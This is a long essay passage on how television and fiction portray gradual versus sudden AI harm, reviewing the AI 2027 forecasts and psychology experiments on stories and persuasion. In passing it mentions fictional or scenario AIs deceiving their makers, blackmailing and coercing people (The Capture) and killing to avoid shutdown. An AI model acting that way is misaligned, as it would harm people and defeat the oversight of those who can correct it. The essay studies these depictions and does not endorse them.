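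The dates have attracted more attention than anything else. Irish Examiner reported that forecasters at the AI Futures Project had pushed autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained of "substantial errors" in news coverage of its revised dates, including an article in *The Guardian*. Its forecasts have since moved earlier. The group now tracks the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and *Q2.5 2026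 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. These newer forecasts assume that nothing except technology slows progress, so they leave out most of what governments might do.

The same update grades the story's early chapters. Reality has moved at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and at 75 per cent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was fairly accurate. The one for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly inaccurate, since China does not appear to have merged its AI projects into one. OpenBrain also had better security in the story than the real companies have. The biggest error was about AI's salience, or how high it ranks among the problems people think important. AI hadn't risen at all in the survey the forecasters had chosen. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up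 programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says this was because they wrote before a study by the research group METR found that the tools were slowing people down.

This self-assessment is unusually thorough, but the forecasters are grading their own work, and they admit that they may have favoured their existing views when choosing numbers for their model. The grades also cover only the part of the story whose dates have passed. Accurate predictions about coding speed in 2026 are weak evidence about whether an AI will deceive its makers, or how a committee would respond if it did.

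Other AI organisations have commissioned fiction, usually as an alternative to stories about catastrophe. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes two contests backed by the Future of Life Institute, whose staff were tired of seeing the Terminator in every article about their work. The institute's worldbuilding contest asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI. In one entry a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another artificial governance programs argue for peace. The Blue Sky contest, run with the group Hollywood, Health & Society, gives prizes for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The first winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally until the town has its first murder in a generation.

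Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, says that people can't mitigate risks they can't imagine or steer towards futures they haven't pictured. The contests help more with picturing futures than with imagining risks, because a brief that asks for a good future leaves little room for a story about how things slowly go wrong. Such a brief might still produce useful material, since Noessel's list of missing stories consisted mostly of remedies, and a script about a town where AI treats people fairly has to include some. The winning script also includes a murder, which suggests that even writers asked to be hopeful want something to go wrong early in the story.

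### Making slow change watchable

None of the five works gets a clear yes to every question:

| Work | Starts from a system in use? | Understandable reasons? | Builds up over many decisions? | Shows why checks fail? | Harm reaches society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Years and Years* | Yes: checkouts, office software | Yes | Yes, but mostly between scenes | Partly: people grumble and give in | Yes, but mainly through politics |
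| "Common People" | No, though the pricing is familiar | Yes | Yes | Partly: cancelling means death | Barely: one couple |
| *The Capture*, series 3 | Partly: armies use AI, but Simon goes much further | At first; later blackmail and force | Partly: reliance on Simon grows off screen | Partly: conspirators run the checks | Yes: a country prepares for war |
| *Cupertino* | Mostly | Partly: many founders are simply greedy | Partly: the cases are separate | Yes: local lawyers depend on the companies | Yes: many kinds of victim |
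| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Partly: many steps, then one vote | Yes: rivalry, and work too fast to follow | Yes |

These works tend either to make motives understandable or to show society broadly. "Common People" makes every choice understandable by focusing on one marriage, while *Cupertino* covers a whole industry and spends less time on anyone's reasons. Only *AI 2027* clearly does both, but it has almost no characters and follows a company and two governments, which would be hard to film.

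Writers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. The most obvious is the time jump. *Years and Years* covers fifteen years in about six hours, or 24 minutes a year, so it must leave out nearly everything. The first things to go are the dull events where someone might have changed course, such as a consultation, a failed strike or a poorly attended council meeting. Change then looks smoother and harder to stop than it would be. Jedlička's complaint that people in these scenarios hardly do anything would apply to many montages.

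Following the same household throughout gives the audience someone to care about, but it also means that national troubles have to keep happening to one family. Within fifteen years the Lyonses lose their savings in a bank failure and a career to software, and one of them drowns in the Channel while trying to bring his partner to Britain. Real gradual harm can be spread so thinly that few families would notice a pattern. If a benefits system wrongly refuses one claimant in fifty, nobody in most families will know about it.

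A series with one case per episode can cover companion apps one week and transplants the next. Courtroom drama also gives characters a reason to explain a system aloud, which is otherwise hard to script. But each case needs a plaintiff, a defendant and some sort of result by the end of the hour. Harm with no obvious defendant will rarely appear, and viewers who see a settlement every week may come to think that the courts are dealing with the problem. A writer can counter this by showing harm accumulating across cases, for example if the software from an early episode is still in use when the lawyers need it themselves.

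The price plans in "Common People" turn a slow decline into steps that anyone can count, so the audience knows at once what has changed and what it costs. But because a single company sets the prices, the decline looks like one firm's greed. A whole society's decline also isn't announced in this way. The dated headings of *AI 2027* make its steps easy to count too, and they let readers check the story against events, which almost no other fiction allows. But they also encourage people to treat the dates as the main claim. When the forecasters changed their dates, newspapers reported that destruction had been delayed, although the argument about why companies would race ahead had not changed.

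### Harm without a villain

Television may seem unable to dramatise harm without a villain. *The Capture* and *Cupertino* both have one, and so does *Years and Years*, in Vivienne Rook, even though Muriel blames everyone at the table. ITV's *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* (2024), about innocent people whom faulty accounting software helped to convict, had executives for its audience to be angry with.

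"Common People" shows that a story about harm to one couple doesn't need a villain. Someone at Rivermind must be setting the prices, but that person never appears. The company's friendly saleswoman is a customer herself, and the episode is no less upsetting without a villain. Harm across a whole society is harder to portray this way, partly because a villain saves time. In *The Capture*, the police, the courts and the government all have to fail within six episodes. A secret society explains all of these failures in one scene, whereas honest failures would take a scene or two each.

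The BBC comedy *Ann Droid* (2026) suggests that television could portray at least the early part of the longer version. Sue is 80, widowed and starting to have falls. Her son Michael wants to go back to his wife, and a human carer would be very expensive, so he buys a second-hand robot, played by Diane Morgan. Several neighbours already have one. A brusque driver in a baseball cap delivers the machines. In *Diane Morgan's very human robot*, Harris (2026) likes how ordinary this is and suspects that the real change will look much the same.

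*Ann Droid* shows people adopting AI without a villain. Every decision makes sense, and the AI mostly does them good. Harris warns that anyone who expects a satire on the upheavals to come will be disappointed. Sue hates the robot at first, then grows fond of it, and the two get into scrapes. The nearest thing to social harm is a birthday in a care home, where the robots stand around a fading woman's armchair and sing to her. To make it a story of gradual harm, a writer would have to return to the same street years later, when the local care agency has closed for lack of customers and Sue's neighbours can no longer hire a human carer at any price.

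## Why a detailed story can seem likely

A sequel to *Ann Droid* might follow the street until nobody could hire a human carer. For that to happen, several events would have to occur in turn. Each extra step makes the whole sequence less probable, because that step might not happen. But extra steps can also make a story easier to believe by explaining how one event leads to the next. Psychologists have studied this effect, and how much stories change people's minds, mostly using stories unrelated to AI.

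### Adding causes

The invented story of the county benefits office has roughly five steps, from the first purchase of software to neighbouring counties buying it too. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. A viewer could rightly find every scene likely, even though the whole story would probably not happen. With ten such steps, the chance would fall to about 11%.

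The 80% is made up, but two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. People often judge otherwise, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students about disasters in the coming year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although a California earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

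Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress that year, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%.

Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what a police investigation might conclude. 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop them talking to the police. In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely itself and doesn't come to mind straight away.

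All three experiments are open to a reasonable objection because different people saw the different versions. Someone who reads about an earthquake has been reminded of a danger that the others may have forgotten, and could sensibly give a higher estimate. But that can't explain the errors people made when they saw both versions. Of 115 students, 58% said that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. When the age belonged to a different man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the share of errors fell to 29%.

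Each detail added to a prediction makes the whole less likely to come true, and the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this lesson to futurists, who attach many details to their predictions. By that reasoning, the exact story in *AI 2027* is very improbable, although its dates also make it possible to check.

### Leaving out causes

The opposite mistake is to reject each story as unlikely and conclude that nothing like any of them will happen. Suppose there are four independent routes to serious social harm from AI, through benefits, care work, the courts and the news, and each has a 20% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance of at least one is about 59%. A viewer could watch a film about each route, correctly judge each one unlikely, and still be wrong to think the overall danger small. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability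 by imagining scenarios makes a plan with likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways.

This result depends heavily on the four routes being independent. If they all require the same thing, such as AI becoming cheap enough to replace most staff, they will tend to happen together or not at all. If they always happened together, the chance of at least one would still be only 20%.

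Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, helps to explain why people underrate a broad class of events. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, and spelling out what it includes usually raises their estimate. For example, they would tend to give a higher figure for "a flood caused by an earthquake, a hurricane, a burst dam or anything else" than for "a flood", although both describe the same event. The longer description doesn't narrow the event, so the higher figure isn't necessarily wrong, and people judging the shorter description may have overlooked causes such as burst dams. The theory doesn't establish which estimate is closer to the truth.

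A story about a gradual route to harm describes one particular chain of events, which is improbable, but it may also bring up a route that the viewer had overlooked. A viewer can therefore reasonably leave the cinema thinking that AI is more likely to impoverish many people than they had supposed. It would still be a mistake to think the film's own version of events is more likely than AI impoverishing many people by any route.

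### When a story is a good reason to change one's mind

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that benefits software will wrongly refuse many people, and a 90% chance that appeals would correct this. That leaves a 3% chance of lasting harm. Then she sees the benefits office story and realises that an appeal panel might read the same faulty summary as the caseworkers. If she now thinks appeals have only a 50% chance of working, her estimate should rise to 15%. She has learned a way that appeals can fail, which she could also have learned from one sentence in a report.

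If the film had instead given the manager a bad back and a daughter at university, the story would have been easier to picture, but the viewer would have learned nothing new about appeals. How easily something comes to mind is a poor guide to how common it is. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "-ing", and they listed 6.4 on average. When asked for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, they listed only 2.9, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

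One way to tell the difference is to retell the story in a few plain sentences, without the characters, and see whether it is still convincing. Christiano's argument about easily measured goals is still convincing when retold this way, and so is the benefits office story. But the panel in that story reads the bad summary because a writer decided that it should. A story can show that a safeguard could fail in this way, but we need evidence from real panels to find out how often they depend on the software they are supposed to check.

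### Matching the world and hanging together

Viewers rarely do sums like these and are more likely to notice that something seems off. *Fictionality and perceived realism in experiencing stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) divides perceived realism into external realism, which is how well a story matches the actual world, and narrative realism, which is how coherent the story is. A policeman who answers a mobile phone in 1960s East Berlin violates external realism. Yoda with a handgun would violate narrative realism, because handguns don't belong in *Star Wars*, even though they exist and light sabers don't.

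In Busselle and Bilandzic's model, people assume that a story is realistic until something jars. When a policeman behaves normally, for example, viewers don't think about how realistic he is. Writers can also explain an oddity, for instance by revealing that a man with an odd phone belongs to a secret agency with advanced technology. Busselle and Bilandzic cite focus groups from Hall's *Reading realism* (2003), in which viewers called a programme realistic if it didn't contradict itself and left nothing jarringly unexplained.

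This fits the mixed reviews of *The Capture*, whose technology came to seem believable while its plot was still hard to believe. The jump from taking Simon's advice to obeying him is a failure of narrative realism, and more accurate research into military AI would not have fixed it.

People also tend to be more absorbed in a story, or "transported" by it, when they find it realistic. In *Enjoyment of films as a function of narrative experience*, Bilandzic and Busselle found that both kinds of realism went with deeper involvement in three films from different genres. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man at a college reunion, and those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic. It isn't clear whether realism makes a story more absorbing or absorption makes it seem more realistic.

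### Getting lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe transportation as a state in which a reader's attention, mental images and feelings are all focused on the story. To measure it, they ask readers to rate 15 statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", from 1 to 7. They expected absorbed readers to argue less with the story, to experience it almost as if it had happened to them, and to care what its characters think.

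In their first experiment, 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed half thought such stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did. They also wanted tighter limits on psychiatric patients, though that difference could have been due to chance. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers in a group are spread. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD a large one. Labelling the story as a newspaper report or as fiction made no difference to how absorbed the students were.

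Green and Brock checked whether people who already feared violence were more absorbed by the story, using another 50 students whose views they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those views did not predict absorption. In a later experiment, they used reading instructions to make people less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with what the story implied. This is better evidence that absorption affects what readers believe. One murder is a bad reason to change one's mind about how common murder is, so the result is not reassuring.

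Green and Brock also rewrote the story so that the girl, instead of being murdered, gets the giggles watching a clown blow bubbles. The length and much of the imagery stayed the same, but the average absorption score fell from 74 to 62, on a scale from 15 to 105. A writer who wants to show harm building up through purchases and staffing decisions faces a similar problem, because most of those events are undramatic.

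### How much stories persuade, and for how long

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis. It combines the results of 77 experiments with films, television and radio, involving more than 24,000 people, to estimate an average effect. Compared with people who saw nothing or something unrelated, the audience moved towards the story's message by 0.24 standard deviations on average. If answers follow a bell curve, that takes someone from the middle of the group to just above 59% of it. Programmes made purely to entertain were as persuasive as those made to teach.

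The effect was 0.32 SD in laboratories but only 0.11 SD in everyday settings, where the true effect could be zero. It was 0.27 SD when measured immediately and 0.20 SD when measured more than a day later. These last two figures come from different experiments, so comparing them may understate how much the effect fades. Nearly all the experiments that measured both short-term and later effects found a decline. Only four experiments tested whether a story made people think an issue was more important. Their average effect was 0.16 SD, but the true effect could again be zero, so it is still unclear whether a drama can make an issue seem more important.

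Health researchers have found effects of a similar size. Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues (2025) combined 39 controlled studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* and found an effect of 0.32 SD immediately after the story and 0.23 SD at follow-up. The first figure leaves out one unusual study, and if that study is included, the effect falls to 0.16 SD and could be zero.

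A plain factual message might work just as well as a story. Rahmani and colleagues found no clear difference between stories and other messages with the same content, though they had only 14 comparisons. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that stories had a lead over other messages of 0.14 SD at first and 0.16 SD about two months later on average. The lead would stay the same if the effects of both kinds of message faded equally, so it doesn't show that the stories' effect lasted. Stories also had no clear lead on beliefs, as opposed to attitudes and intentions, and transportation explained only about 0.01 SD of their early advantage. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics changed beliefs more than stories did. A drama's main strength may be that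 it reaches millions of people who would never read a report.

These experiments were mostly about health and prejudice. Researchers usually asked whether people agreed with a message rather than how likely they thought a long chain of events was. Some plots also fail to persuade. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, found that watching conspiracy-themed television did not make people believe in conspiracies. They suspected that their material was too stereotypical, which could also be a problem for takeover plots.

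### What this predicts for gradual and sudden plots

If Tversky and Kahneman are right about motives, a gradual story has an advantage because it can supply causes that most viewers haven't thought of. A story in which the appeal panel reads the same bad summary should make mass poverty seem much more likely than a bare warning would. Explaining that a robot kills people to avoid being switched off should make less difference, since viewers have seen enough robot films to guess the motive themselves. Support theory suggests that a series like *Cupertino*, with a different harm each week, might raise people's estimates of the overall danger more than one long story would.

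External realism should help gradual stories too. Shapiro et al. (2003) found that the more typical a story's events were, the more real it seemed, and an office buying software is a very typical event. But familiar settings are also easier to check, since thousands of viewers will know how a benefits office works and none has first-hand knowledge of a robot army. Busselle and Bilandzic argue that audiences judge a story by the standards of its genre, so a science fiction film can leave unexplained an uprising that a realistic drama would have to explain. A gradual story also has more steps at which viewers can find something implausible.

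Takeover plots generally transport audiences more than gradual ones because they offer danger and suspense, but "Common People" shows that a slow decline can also be tense if a character the audience cares about might die. Transportation probably depends on how much is at stake for someone on screen, and a sudden plot establishes those stakes sooner.

The theories differ most clearly about detail. The conjunction fallacy suggests that a scene in which the manager explains her six-minute target should make the later collapse more believable. But if the scene is dull, transportation theory predicts that viewers will become less absorbed in the story and start to argue with it. The theories also differ about plot holes. In Green and Brock's second experiment, absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes, so viewers of an exciting film may overlook a gap that would ruin a quiet one. Busselle and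 Bilandzic, however, expect the gap itself to break the absorption.

An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by giving people the same story with either two or five causal steps, keeping length and suspense equal. It would need to ask them how likely the story's ending is and how likely any harm of that general kind is. People who learn about a new mechanism may have good reason to raise both estimates, but if they rate the story's ending as more likely than the general harm, they have made the same mistake as the students who were asked about the heart attack.

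## Experiments with fictional stories

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing a gradual AI plot with a sudden one. Three searches of the preprint site arXiv and one of the wider web, for experiments with AI fiction or *Black Mirror*, found none. One may still exist, because no search named the contrast between gradual and sudden plots, and none covered PubMed, a large index of medical research. Researchers have tested the broader question of whether fiction about robots, rebellions or a person's own future changes opinions.

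### Robots on screen

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of science fiction changes their opinions of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. They summarised the experiment, *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), for the political science website Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans said which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had science fiction freshly in mind. The reminder made no significant difference overall. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either, as Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey.

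The effect did depend on how much science fiction people had seen. Heavy viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the questions about films came first. Young and Carpenter don't give effect sizes in their summary. They also didn't assign anyone to watch films, so heavy viewers may have opposed the weapons for some other reason. Mentioning films is also a much weaker treatment than showing one. Most Americans have already encountered the idea of a murderous robot, so another mention may add little, even if the first encounter changed their views. When people answered in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They were more likely to give moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

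In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students parts of the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", in which a company copies a woman's mind and makes the copy run her house. One group saw only the scene where the copy learns what she is, which lasts about four and a half minutes. A second group also saw the scene where weeks of sensory deprivation break her resistance. A third group saw both scenes and another of her at work, about 12 minutes in all. Students who saw all three scenes felt more concern for the copy than those who saw one. But the groups did not differ in their views of sentient AI in general, such as whether humanity would be better off with it, whether people should be able to own it and how likely it was to exist one day.

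Of these experiments, Brandt's comes closest to varying the number of steps in an AI story. The extra steps did not make sentient AI seem more likely, but this is weak evidence. The story is about people harming an AI, so it has little to do with AI harming society, and every group saw some of it. With about 34 students in each group, Brandt could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more, roughly three times the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for films and programmes. Another 67 people started the survey but didn't complete it. If the longer clips led more people to quit, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

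In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students a whole film and followed up with them later. Of these students, 29 watched *Robot & Frank*, about an elderly burglar and his care robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The films are about the same length, had the same IMDb score, and absorbed the students equally. Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 5 how clear an idea they had of what care robots could do, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one.

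Students who had seen the film *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher on having a clear idea of care robots, and about 16 days later they were still 0.97 points ahead. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect path. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots suited them, and those students tended to be more willing to use one. But the researchers randomized only which film each student saw, and someone who already liked robots might well find it easier to list their uses. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology could put some people off it, which would help explain why the film made so little difference overall. They think a film about dangerous technology might have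 had a more negative effect.

In experiments by Rapp and colleagues (2014), people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but they relied more on information from a story with an ordinary setting. Viewers may therefore learn more about the world from a gradual story set in a benefits office than from one about a robot army. In a study by Mara and Appel (2015), people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about the same robot.

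*Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) put people inside a fiction about everyday AI, a living room of the future with media that adapted to whoever was sitting there. They liked the room but found it odd that the AI was in control while presenting them as the ones in charge. Some could not believe that there was no large corporation behind it. Participants became more uncomfortable when the researchers asked if they would like such a system at home. A writer depicting gradual harm from AI would want to produce much the same unease. But the participants already believed that companies collect their data in countless ways, and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the room added to their unease.

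### Dystopian fiction and rebellion

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three larger experiments on stories about tyrannical governments. The dystopian groups read a passage from a novel and then watched 16 to 18 minutes of clips from the film version, while a control group in each experiment saw nothing. The first experiment compared *The Hunger Games* with *Divergent* among 272 adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The second compared *The Hunger Games* with violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films among 408 students from 28 colleges. The third compared *The Hunger Games* with news coverage of the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand among 293 students at one university.

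All participants then rated how justified various actions are against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Across the three experiments, those who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated armed rebellion 27 on average, compared with 20 among those who had seen nothing. Their ratings were also 6 points higher for both violent protest and property damage, and about 5 points higher for cyber-attacks. Ratings for civil disobedience were just over 70 in both groups. The *Fast and Furious* scenes had no significant effect, although they contained nearly as many minutes of violence.

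In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe increases of seven or eight percentage points. These are points on the slider, so they don't mean that seven or eight more people in every hundred came to accept rebellion. Even after the film, the average answer on armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always".

*The Hunger Games*, a story about a murderous government, made violent resistance more acceptable to viewers but did not lower their trust in real politicians. That trust averaged 39 out of 100 among viewers and 37 among those who had seen nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. Support for open debate rose by about 3 points. A film about an AI takeover might similarly make it seem right to smash a hostile machine without making viewers more worried about the software used in their workplaces. This is only a guess, since neither of the dystopian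 stories is about AI.

The third experiment is less convincing than the other two. For each of the five actions, the difference between the *Hunger Games* group and the group that saw nothing could have been due to chance. Jones and Paris found this even though they used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. The *Hunger Games* group differed more clearly from the Thai news group. Jones and Paris take this as a sign that fiction can be more powerful than real events, but their news reports also mentioned that Thailand's government was democratically elected, which may have made students consider whether the protesters had a good case. The reports also had no build-up or ending, so the difference could have come from the storytelling, the protesters' cause or fiction itself.

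Participants who guess a study's hypothesis may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Jones and Paris checked for this by asking people what the study was for, and only two out of 973 guessed a hypothesis correctly. They also found no clear sign that the film had more effect on people who already knew *The Hunger Games*, whereas in Young and Carpenter's survey only the keenest science fiction viewers reacted.

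### Stories about one's own life

In the largest and most recent of these studies, *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made each participant the main character. They wanted to increase psychological closeness, which is how near a risk feels to a person's own life in time, place, likelihood and social connection. Participants first fill in a form about their circumstances and routines, and an AI program uses the answers to write an opening in which something goes wrong in their life. Other programs predict how it would affect them and turn this into a plot, which stays hidden. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. Participants accepted about one suggestion in six. The AI mostly supplied facts and physical detail, and participants wrote about the feelings themselves.

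For the first experiment, 1,007 American adults signed up through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to the government grants that fund specialist training. Another group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. Researchers had used this story before to build support for science. The rest used the same writing system as the first group for an unrelated story about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

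The second experiment had 894 participants and the same three groups, but the topic was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. The reading group read a NATO workshop's scenario of such an attack. This comparison is fairer than the one in the first experiment, where the girl's story was about a success of science and the writers' stories were about the harm from cutting it.

| Effect of writing about oneself | Science funding | Satellite security |
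|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 SD | 0.38 SD |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 SD (could be chance) | 0.67 SD |

The experiments measured closeness with questions such as whether people could imagine being affected and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. The attitude questions were about support for the policy. For example, participants in the satellite experiment rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. The average was 72 for those who wrote about the attack, 62 for those who read about it and 58 for those who wrote about something else. The system worked about as well on people who disliked AI as on people who liked it.

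Everyone who watches a film sees the same story, so the people who read a story are a better guide to what films can do than the people who wrote one. Subtracting one row of the table from another gives the effect of reading compared with unrelated writing. Reading an ordinary story made the risk feel closer, by 0.44 SD in the science experiment and 0.52 SD in the satellite one. Attitudes about what should be done changed by only −0.06 and 0.12 SD, and both changes could be due to chance.

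Ashkinaze and colleagues think the writers' attitudes changed more in the satellite experiment than in the science experiment because fewer people had made up their minds about the topic. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the science experiment, among people who said they knew little about the subject, writers' attitudes were 0.32 SD more favourable than readers', but there was no difference among everyone else. The explanation is plausible, but the attitude questions also changed between the experiments. The science experiment, which came first, had only two, and one asked what share of all federal spending should go to medical research, which few people are likely to have thought about before.

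If the explanation is right, it is unclear which topic AI resembles. People often hear about AI, and many will have settled views on whether it is dangerous. Far fewer will have thought about what happens when an appeal panel reads the same software summary as the office whose decision it is reviewing. A story about a specific mechanism like this might therefore change more minds than a story about AI in general.

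Neither experiment was about AI risk, but one scenario was gradual and the other sudden. The long wait for a specialist results from budget decisions and has no villain, while the attack on satellites is deliberate. Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both, so a slow administrative failure can apparently feel as near as an attack. Compared with the reading group, attitudes moved more than three times as much for the attack. The experiments also differed in topic, questions, the reading group's story and the time allowed for writing, so this doesn't show that sudden plots are more persuasive. Ashkinaze and colleagues have published their code, and other researchers can change the scenario by editing one text file, so it should be fairly easy to compare a gradual AI story with a takeover using the same questions for both.

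### Whether closeness changes attitudes

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried to find out whether people changed their attitudes because the risk felt closer. Their mediation analysis multiplied how much the writing increased closeness by how strongly closeness was associated with support for the policy among people who had the same task. In the satellite experiment, the analysis attributed 0.24 SD of the writers' 0.54 SD lead over the readers to closeness, and about 0.31 SD to everything else. In the science experiment, it attributed the whole 0.16 SD lead to closeness.

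In the science experiment, the stories improved attitudes by only 0.10 SD compared with unrelated writing, although the calculated effect of closeness was 0.33 SD. Either something else about the stories reduced support for science funding, or closeness has less influence than the calculation assumes.

There is good reason to doubt the calculation, because the experiments randomly assigned who wrote which story but not who felt close to the issue, and people answered both sets of questions in the same sitting. Someone who already wants more money for satellite security may therefore say that it feels relevant to her life. A general tendency to agree with things could also raise both answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated that a hidden influence of this kind would have to be fairly strong to cancel the result, creating a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes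 of about 0.4 in the science experiment and about 0.6 in the satellite one. But some of the questions were very similar. In the satellite experiment, people rated how relevant the subject felt to their lives as one measure of closeness, and how important it was to them personally as one measure of attitudes.

Transportation, or absorption in the story, seems to have mattered less than closeness. In the two experiments combined, closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD of the effect on attitudes compared with reading, closeness leading to absorption for 0.05 SD, and absorption alone for almost none. This breakdown assumes that closeness makes a story more absorbing, but absorption could just as well increase closeness.

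The participants' comments are more informative about how the stories worked. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite stories were about things people had not realised they depended on, such as card payments. A gradual route to harm from AI also involves dependence that people don't notice until something fails, so a story could make them aware of it in the same way.

Specific details helped some people and annoyed others. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason for praising the science stories and also the second most common complaint. Some participants accepted that patients wait that long but not that cuts to science funding were the cause. Gradual stories are especially open to this objection because they have many steps. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".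 Attitudes still changed more in that experiment, so a story can apparently persuade an audience that includes many doubters.

Another complaint was that the personal story left too little room for the policy. Roughly one in eight complaints about the science stories were similar to this. One in six complaints about the satellite stories were that they described a bad day without explaining how the attack had caused it or what policy could prevent it. A film about one mother's fight with a benefits office would run the same risk. Ashkinaze and colleagues also acknowledge that their system could make an invented danger feel close, so how close a danger feels does not indicate whether it is real.

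### Short sessions and immediate answers

Most of these participants saw or wrote very little. The writing took six or seven minutes, the *Hunger Games* clips lasted less than 18 minutes, and only Appel and colleagues showed a whole film. None of the researchers tested a whole series. Six episodes might have a larger effect than one, or the audience might get used to the subject. Clips are a particularly poor test of gradual stories. Action and violence took up about seven minutes of the *Hunger Games* footage, and scenes like that still work outside the film, but an 18-minute clip of *Years and Years* would lose most of what makes the story gradual.

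Nearly all the participants also had a reason to pay attention, such as a fee, course credit or a prize draw. Ashkinaze and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 studies on Prolific with a 98% approval rating, and they removed anyone who failed an attention check. This is a sensible way to measure how a story affects people who pay attention to it. At home, people look at their phones or watch something else, which may be one reason Rahmani and colleagues found smaller effects in everyday settings than in laboratories. Ashkinaze and colleagues matched their samples to the American population by age, sex and party, but people who do online studies for money may still be unusually comfortable writing with AI.

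Only Appel and colleagues asked their questions again later, and the effect that lasted was a clear idea of care robots. We don't know whether the new attitudes to satellite security lasted even a week. Opinions on rarely discussed subjects may change back as easily as they changed. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, which they might not actually do. Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that dystopian fiction alone would lead anyone to take to the streets and damage property.

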